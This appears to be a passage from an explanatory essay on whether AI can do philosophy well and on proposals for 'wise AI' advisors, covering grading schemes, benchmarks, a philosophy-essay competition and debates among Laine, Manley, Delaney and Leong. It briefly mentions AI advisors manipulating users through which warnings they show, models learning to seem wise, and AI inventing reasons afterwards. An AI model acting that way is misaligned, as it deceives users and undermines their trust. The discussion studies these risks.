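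Dai also doubted that human grading would be safe once a superhuman AI was optimising for good grades. He pointed out that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of their views must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose their own philosophical tradition on the rest of humanity or somehow have AI reproduce the whole range of traditions, and he found neither acceptable. Carlsmith had compared this to the familiar problem of whose values an AI should have, and didn't try to settle it. Dai later added that there was one narrow way out, if the AIs themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy and see why that is a reason to pause. He expected them to lack that insight too, unless somebody worked on it.

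### Grading beyond human ability

Bentham's Bulldog describes two plans for when AI philosophy becomes too good for people to grade. The first, a ladder, relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, many philosophers can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's work is very good, although they couldn't have written it.

Human philosophers would first grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, trying to ignore whether they themselves agree with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to improve the systems until they were somewhat better than most human philosophers. Those systems would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. Developers could also train several different sets of graders and trust the conclusions they converged on.

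Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this might not lead to the truth. The ideal Kantian, who judges actions by moral duties, might reason exactly as well as the ideal utilitarian, who judges them by their effects on everyone's welfare. A grader who rewards only skill would then have no reason to prefer either. Graders might also be unable to recognise better work beyond some level. The initial graders might share a blind spot and train it into systems that then pass it on. Separate sets of graders wouldn't reveal the mistake if they had all learned from the same philosophers and books.

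The second plan comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, and Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably the most promising. It has three steps:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of principles for forming beliefs. One might put a lot of weight on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well.
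2. They test the AIs on questions with answers that people can check, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They put philosophical questions to the most successful AI, or combine the answers of several that did well.

The plan assumes that methods which work on checkable questions also work on uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog notes that this may be false, particularly in ethics, where reaching the right view may require starting with the right intuitions. The test also can't distinguish between constitutions that differ only in ways that never affect a checkable answer. Two AIs could make identical forecasts and prove the same theorems but disagree about how much animal suffering matters. Because the plan requires superintelligent AI, it can't help with decisions people have to make before such AI exists.

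Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that AI could ever find the truth about important moral questions. The estimate covers only whether this is possible, not when it might happen or how likely anyone is to do it. Even if AIs don't find the right answers, Bentham's Bulldog thinks they will probably get closer to them than humans do.

One of the main arguments that AI could do philosophy well is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and gave them some philosophical knowledge as a by-product. Developers who deliberately train AI to think clearly should be able to do at least as well. But several of the examples of this knowledge are rejections of theories, such as logical positivism, which held that statements about the world are meaningless unless people can test them. Seeing that a theory is wrong is usually easier than finding the right one. The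 analogy therefore gives more reason to expect AI that avoids known mistakes than AI that settles ethics.

### Evidence that philosophy lags

AI has recently made enormous progress in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the proof came via Claude and was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

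Dai worried that models would have too few examples to learn how philosophers come up with good new ideas. The mathematical results show that AI can find new ideas in at least one very abstract subject. But in mathematics, AI can try many approaches and discard those that a proof checker rejects, and philosophy has nothing similar. Progress in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence about how well AI will do philosophy, though if AI turns out to be bad at philosophy, a general inability to reason is a less likely explanation.

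In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, which is harder to check. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one to the other, and the models had to guess which one the researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and the other models did about as well as chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that experienced researchers would score 77%.

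Those others included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of carrying out tasks autonomously. Each model's margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. But these results show no sign that the models' strengths elsewhere have carried over to judging research.

The gap between models and humans may mean less than it seems to. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. It also improved from 48% to 60% when given more time to think. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources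 to form a considered opinion.

The test shows that models can be poor at judging work that a computer can't score, but it doesn't show how good they are at philosophy. It rewards agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The proposals were also for experiments, so people could eventually find out whether some of them were any good.

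The most important result for philosophy may be how little the human researchers agreed with each other. Baig and colleagues found that the researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, barely better than chance. After discussion, and counting only strongly confident judgments, the figure rose to 68%. These were safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, and philosophers might do better. But the first step of the ladder depends on human experts grading consistently, and these researchers needed a good deal of help to do so.

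Saad called for tests of philosophical reasoning in 2024. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents an index that combines three tests of the kinds of argument people use in philosophy and in thinking about the future of AI.

*AI Philosophy Competition* (Goodsell and Thornley, 2026) invited up to three essays per entrant on any philosophical topic. AI had to do most of the writing, though people could guide it, and entrants had to explain how they had produced each essay. Professional philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, are judging the essays. Forethought is paying for prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

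AI agents could enter on their own only if a human "custodian" gave a real name and email address. One agent, called Clips, wrote an essay of about 2,300 words but had trouble with this rule. It emailed Justin Weinberg, who runs the philosophy news site Daily Nous (*A Request from an AI*, Weinberg 2026).

The competition should show how good AI's philosophical essays can be when people help to produce them and choose which ones to submit. It will be less informative about how often AI writes bad philosophy, or whether AI can tell good philosophy from bad. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a second contest, a one-time prize for essays in the philosophy of mind that people may write with AI's help. Its results will be even harder to interpret, because entrants don't have to use AI and must remove anything that would reveal whether they did. In both contests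 the judges can recognise an original and well-argued essay, but they have no independent way to check that its conclusion is true.

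## Wise AI advisors and the case against wise machines

David Manley, one of the competition's judges, distinguished AI that helps people think better from AI that is itself wise or reaches philosophical conclusions for them. Jimmy Alfonso Licon, a runner-up, argued for AI that reaches the conclusions. He pointed out that people have outsourced tasks for thousands of years, and thought that philosophers who care about finding deep truths should help build artificial philosophers that will be better at finding them. But if people can't check the artificial philosophers' answers, they will have to take them on trust.

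A wise AI advisor is meant to avoid this by helping people decide while leaving the decision to them. It only partly succeeds if nobody can follow the reasons for its advice, so its success depends a good deal on what its wisdom consists of.

### Wisdom as stored experience

In the essays that won AI Impacts' largest prize, Rudolf Laine argued that a lot of wisdom comes from amortised optimisation, which means solving a problem by applying the results of past data and computation. The alternative is direct optimisation, which means searching through the possibilities on the spot. For example, someone new to a city plans a drive by comparing routes on a map, while a taxi driver who has worked there for twenty years already knows to avoid the bridge on a Friday afternoon. She learned this from thousands of earlier trips and may not be able to explain how she knows.

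People can also use the results of other people's efforts. Laine's example was the Fuegians, an indigenous people of South America, who make arrows in 14 steps with seven tools and six materials. No single person could have invented the method, but anyone can learn it from their elders. Laine described a wise person as someone who is good at using such results to produce new ones, and noted that this doesn't make the person morally good.

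This account helps explain why wisdom matters for avoiding large-scale errors. If a plan has ten steps and each step has ten options, there are ten billion possible plans, far too many for anyone to consider. Planners need rules of thumb to discard most of them, and these rules mostly come from experience. Language models learn from an enormous amount of past writing, so on this account they should already have some wisdom. Laine thought the models of 2024 did resemble a senior colleague who knows the best established practice, but were bad at weighing evidence, which people often need to do to use stored knowledge well.

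He also asked whether rapid AI progress would make accumulated wisdom less useful. When life changes quickly, old experience loses some of its value, which is why parents now ask their children for help with technology. To study this, he built a simple model. Let I(t) be the amount of fresh thinking in the world at time t, and let w(s, t) be the share of the results from an earlier time s that are still relevant at time t. The stock of useful past results, A(t), and its ratio to fresh thinking, r(t), are then:

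A(t) = ∫ I(s) w(s, t) ds, over all times s before t

r(t) = A(t) / I(t)

People gain more from using past results as r rises, and more from thinking afresh as it falls. Only changes in r have meaning in the model, not its particular value.

Suppose results never go out of date. If the amount of thinking grows steadily at 2% a year, the stock settles at 50 years' worth of thinking at the current rate (1 divided by 0.02). At 20% growth, it settles at only five years' worth. So faster growth makes stored wisdom less important, but not irrelevant.

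Laine combined three patterns of growth (none, polynomial and exponential) with three assumptions about how results go out of date (never, after a fixed period, or gradually). r doesn't keep falling towards zero in any of the nine cases. It usually levels off, but it rises for ever if results never go out of date and thinking grows more slowly than exponentially. Laine says it also keeps rising when growth is polynomial and results go out of date gradually, but this seems to be a slip, because r levels off in that case under his own assumptions.

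The model counts all past thinking as useful until it goes out of date, so it doesn't account for thinking that was wrong from the start. It also describes the ratio in the long run, and Laine warned that it is less useful for the period just after a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, which may be when people most need good advice.

Laine was fairly hopeful that AI could help people plan. Planners can simulate how governments and companies would react when history offers few precedents, as with advanced AI, and language models could make such exercises much cheaper. He was less hopeful about cases in which people have the wrong framework, like the astronomers who thought the Earth was at the centre of the universe. They could keep their theory by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the paths of the planets. Laine suggested that people look for better theories partly because this kind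 of mess annoys them. If an AI assistant had added the epicycles in the background, the astronomers might never have noticed that anything was wrong.

In 2024 he supported his doubts by observing that nobody had credited a language model with the main idea of even a decent research paper. AI's recent results in mathematics have made that evidence outdated. His worry about hidden complexity still seems reasonable, though, because a new framework changes which questions people ask, unlike a proof, which answers an existing question.

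### Whether to trust wisdom that nobody can explain

Manley doubted that stored experience makes a judgment wise. In comments that AI Impacts published, he pointed out that following inherited practices is only sometimes wise. At best, an arrow-maker knows that many generations have improved the method and that she is unlikely to do better by starting again. At worst, she copies her ancestors out of superstition and keeps a harmful custom alive. She uses amortised optimisation in both cases, so it can't be what separates wise judgments from unwise ones. Manley thought the difference was whether people can state good reasons for trusting what they inherited. He added that some ideas survive because they spread easily, even though they do nothing for the people who hold them.

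He was responding to Laine's original submission, which made a bolder claim than the final version. Laine's revised essays contain a good example for the other side. Manioc, a South American root, is slightly poisonous unless people prepare it by a long traditional method. Someone who asked why they did this, and heard only that they had always done it that way, might try just boiling it. She would feel fine and perhaps persuade her friends to do the same, then fall ill twenty years later without suspecting the cause.

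But this example doesn't refute Manley. A cook can have a good reason to trust the tradition without knowing what the poison is. For instance, the cook may know that a whole community has eaten this way for centuries and stayed healthy. An AI's advice on an unprecedented problem doesn't yet have a track record like that.

Manley recommended reading Laine alongside Oscar Delaney, who opposed building wise AI for now. In *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, Delaney rejected the competition's definition of wisdom as too close to simply thinking well, and instead defined wisdom as "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". People can easily state their intuitions but often can't say where they came from, and the reasons they give may be invented afterwards.

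Delaney worried about a period in which AI has better intuitions than people but isn't reliable enough to trust blindly. He thought developers should first build something like a "Peter Singer AI", after the moral philosopher, which would start from widely shared moral intuitions and carefully work out what follows, in a way that let people check every step. He wanted developers to avoid a "Dalai Lama AI" whose insights nobody could verify. People would still make the overall moral judgments. He was willing to hand important decisions to an AI that didn't have to explain itself, but only once people were very confident it was trustworthy.

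The dispute is partly about what "wise" means, since the competition's definition includes a careful reasoner who avoids large errors. The practical advice is still useful, but it requires Delaney's AI to report truthfully how it reached its conclusions, and a model can invent reasons afterwards just as people do. Legible reasoning (whose steps another person can follow and check) also has to start from premises, and Delaney left those to human intuition, which Dai thinks is badly flawed.

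*Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, suggests a way to combine the two views. It divides wisdom into strategies for dealing with a problem and "metacognitive" strategies for managing those strategies, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. An AI might know many rules of thumb but be unable to tell when one doesn't apply. Johnson and colleagues think current AI is weaker at metacognition and that developers should concentrate on it. An AI with good metacognition would meet Manley's objection if it could also explain why it trusted a particular rule. The paper is an opinion article that proposes a direction for research, and it doesn't show that anyone can train these abilities.

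### Four ways to train an advisor

Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, compared four methods. He called his assessments "hot-takes".

| Approach | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Train a separate model to imitate each of several wise people | Developers can compare the model with the person | Good data is scarce, and wise people may be dead or unwilling |
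| Direct | Train a model on human examples and ratings | Powerful, and already the standard method | The model may learn to sound wise |
| Principled | Work out what wisdom is, then build an AI on those principles | The most coherent advice, if it worked | Nobody is likely to finish, and a partial theory would have large gaps |
| Scattergun | Show people relevant sayings and stories from a fixed collection | The model has less room to manipulate people | The advice is disconnected and hard to apply |

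Leong preferred imitation, mainly because it gives the model a safer target. Ratings reward a model for seeming wise, but an imitation model has to predict what a particular person would say. Developers can check those predictions by asking the person or, if the person is dead, by testing the model on some of their writing that was held back from training.

He also thought wisdom comes in whole systems that people can't safely mix. Warren Buffett might give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual growth, but someone who followed half of each man's advice might do badly at both. Raters with different outlooks could easily train such a mixture into a single model. Separate imitations would keep each outlook intact, and because they would often disagree, users would be less likely to trust any of them too much.

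The other approaches have their uses. Leong suspected that fifty years might not be enough to work out the principles of wisdom, since each new theory would reveal large blind spots in the last. But he thought a few core principles might be enough to build a system that could then improve itself. The scattergun approach is weak because it can't write anything new, but Leong saw this limit as its main attraction. Letting a powerful model explain how to apply each saying brings back the risk of manipulation.

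Linh Chi Nguyen found the overview useful but wasn't convinced that imitation was the best approach. Bradford Saad, who had nominated the entry for a top prize, praised its comparison of rival proposals and their obstacles. Checking an imitation shows only whether the model matches the person, but a wise person may have poor judgment about superintelligent AI, which the model will copy. Leong hoped that imitations could surpass the original people by debating and advising one another, but developers couldn't check the result by asking anyone what they would have said.

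### The wisdom explosion

Many people in AI safety worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. In his other prize-winning essay, *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong suggested aiming for a similar process that increases wisdom. This could happen inside a single AI, but he preferred a group of organisations in which people and AI advisors make one another wiser.

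The feedback loop depends on wisdom making it easier to gain more wisdom. A wiser group is better at choosing advisors and deciding which of its assumptions to question, so it becomes wiser still. Leong thought the group might not need to be very wise at the start, as long as it wasn't too ideological to change its mind.

Leong's case for preferring a wisdom explosion to an intelligence explosion is mostly about who would benefit. He expected powerful AI to spread, because researchers publish their work and spies steal it. He also expected it to help reckless people most, because careful people need time to work out what to do. He thought reckless people were less likely to want wisdom technology, and might be too unwise to start the process or use the results well. If they did get the technology, they might realise how foolish they had been. Leong also hoped that a wisdom explosion could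 begin with fairly weak models, since wise people aren't always exceptionally clever, and so would do less to speed up AI in general.

He raised several doubts himself, including the shortage of problems with known answers on which to train wisdom. OpenAI's o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer, made him less confident that weak models would be enough. He also admitted that the whole idea might be incoherent, but thought it was still worth investigating.

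Neither of the judges who commented on his entry discussed the wisdom explosion. Its weakest part seems to be the feedback loop. A group that overrates its own judgment will choose advisors who share its mistakes, and will become more confident without becoming wiser. To the group, this could look just like a wisdom explosion. The hope that bad actors would reform applies only to those who are confused about what they want.

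### Leong's later work

Leong later led a project on wise AI advisors at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on AI safety research. In 2025 he began *Wise AI Wednesdays*, a series of weekly posts on wise AI and related subjects, with a particular interest in advisors rather than agents that act directly in the world.

By then he no longer wanted to concentrate on imitation. He still found it promising but thought it would be arrogant to settle on one method so early. Funding had been easier to find than he expected, so he put more effort into building the field. He also wanted people to try training advisors and keep a journal of what happened. For the time being he ranked this above formal experiments, since a journal can record many problems that nobody thought to measure. Journals are a sensible way to find ideas, but they won't show whether people who use an advisor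 make better decisions.

In April 2026 he published an essay on whether humanity could survive the rise of human-level AI. He later reposted its reading list on wise AI separately, warning that the list was very outdated because he had been busy with other projects.

Leong has also become less sure that the work is safe. In later comments, he worried that most kinds of wisdom might speed up AI progress, though he wondered whether this still mattered if AI was already improving itself. Two criticisms of the plan troubled him deeply. One was that it would have been a great plan for November 2022, and the other was that a lack of wisdom might be one of the main limits on AI capabilities. The second undermines his earlier argument that wisdom technology would add little to AI's general power. Another commenter thought AI companies might train for something like wisdom anyway, because it is useful.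 If so, independent projects would do less harm by speeding AI up, but would also make less difference.

### Tools that leave the judgment to people

Other proposals give AI a smaller role. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, runners-up in the competition, wanted institutions that advise governments, such as the research organisation RAND, to start building AI systems that support decisions. These systems would answer the questions officials should have asked as well as the ones they did. At first they would mostly summarise the views of human experts. Later they would guide the experts' discussions, and eventually they might largely replace the experts.

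Acharya considered automating the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately, see a summary of what the others think, and revise their answers over several rounds. An AI could begin by writing the summaries and later suggest better questions. The proposal was only a plan, and Nguyen thought it wasn't concrete enough to make it much easier to carry out. In the plan's last stage, officials would still make the decisions, but they might have no separate group of experts to tell them when the AI was wrong.

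Richard Yetter Chappell proposed using AI to map the philosophical literature. The map would place every paper in PhilPapers, a large philosophy database, by its contribution and the papers it cites. Philosophers could then see where the main disagreements lie and which objections nobody has answered. Chappell hoped this would encourage them to fill real gaps instead of writing whatever they could get past journal referees. He also suggested publishing papers first and reviewing them afterwards.

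Maximilian Noichl, another runner-up, built a small version in a pilot study that used automated tools to map some of the literature on the philosophy of AI. He thought it was reasonable to doubt that language models like those of 2024 could soon produce interesting philosophy on their own, but that they could clearly help organise what people had written. In the judges' comments published by AI Impacts, Saad called the pilot a sort of proof of concept for Chappell's idea. A fuller test would check whether philosophers with such a map notice gaps or answer objections better than those without one.

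Paal Kvarberg had also built and experimented with prototypes. His tools help people draw their beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each claim depends on others. A user could see which evidence supports the main premises of an argument and how much the conclusion would change if one of them were false. This is close to the legible reasoning Delaney wanted. Nguyen liked the prototypes but doubted they would have a big effect.

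In 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and others at Forethought worked on AI tools for reasoning and coordination. One of their design sketches describes "angels on the shoulder", products that might help people make more decisions they would endorse. Leong has suggested a simple tool of this kind, a bot that warns you before you post something online that you would later regret by your own standards. He has also proposed a tool that checks major decisions for obvious mistakes and another that identifies the main reason two groups disagree.

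Forethought's sketches are designs, so they can't show whether the products would work. Leong's bot would be fairly easy to test, since researchers could ask people a month later which posts they regretted. Tools for rare, important decisions would be much harder to test. They might also influence people more than they appear to, because an advisor can change someone's decision by choosing which warnings to show. This is a mild form of the manipulation problem Carlsmith raised.

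### Better strategy for bad purposes

Even an advisor that works well may help the wrong people. Dai (2025) argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that people could have seen around 2013 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had a bad plan in trying to build a world-changing AI with good values, even if the technical problem had turned out to be easy. In the discussion, he pointed out that cryptographers have sometimes found flaws in "provably secure" systems years after the proofs became available to the whole research community. A small team working quickly and in secret would be much more likely to miss something.

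Dai wondered why more people hadn't objected, and concluded that humans are terrible at strategy as well as philosophy. He thought bad strategy might be the greater danger. People who are good at strategy but bad at philosophy can realise that they may be missing something and slow down, while those with the opposite strengths may avoid philosophical mistakes and still cause a disaster in some other way.

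This seems to be a strong reason to make AI better at strategy, but Dai called that "even more of a double-edged blade" than making it better at philosophy. Like wisdom, strategic skill would help the AI or its users pursue bad goals as well as good ones. Dai thought improving human strategic thinking was more reliably good, but saw no obvious way to do it.

One commenter replied that developers could reduce the danger by building tools that make groups of people better at strategy. This would probably help with the risk from AI's own goals, since a tool that answers questions has fewer chances to act on a plan than an independent agent. It would help less with the risk from people, because armies and companies are groups too. Laine's essays suggest that the largest groups might gain most. Big organisations have rarely out-thought small ones because people share their thoughts slowly, and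 he expected AI to have less trouble combining its efforts.

The choice of tool may therefore matter more than whether its users are human. A tool that helps rivals negotiate or check each other's promises is less useful to someone acting alone than one for making secret plans. But the negotiation tool wouldn't be entirely safe, since conspirators also need to coordinate.
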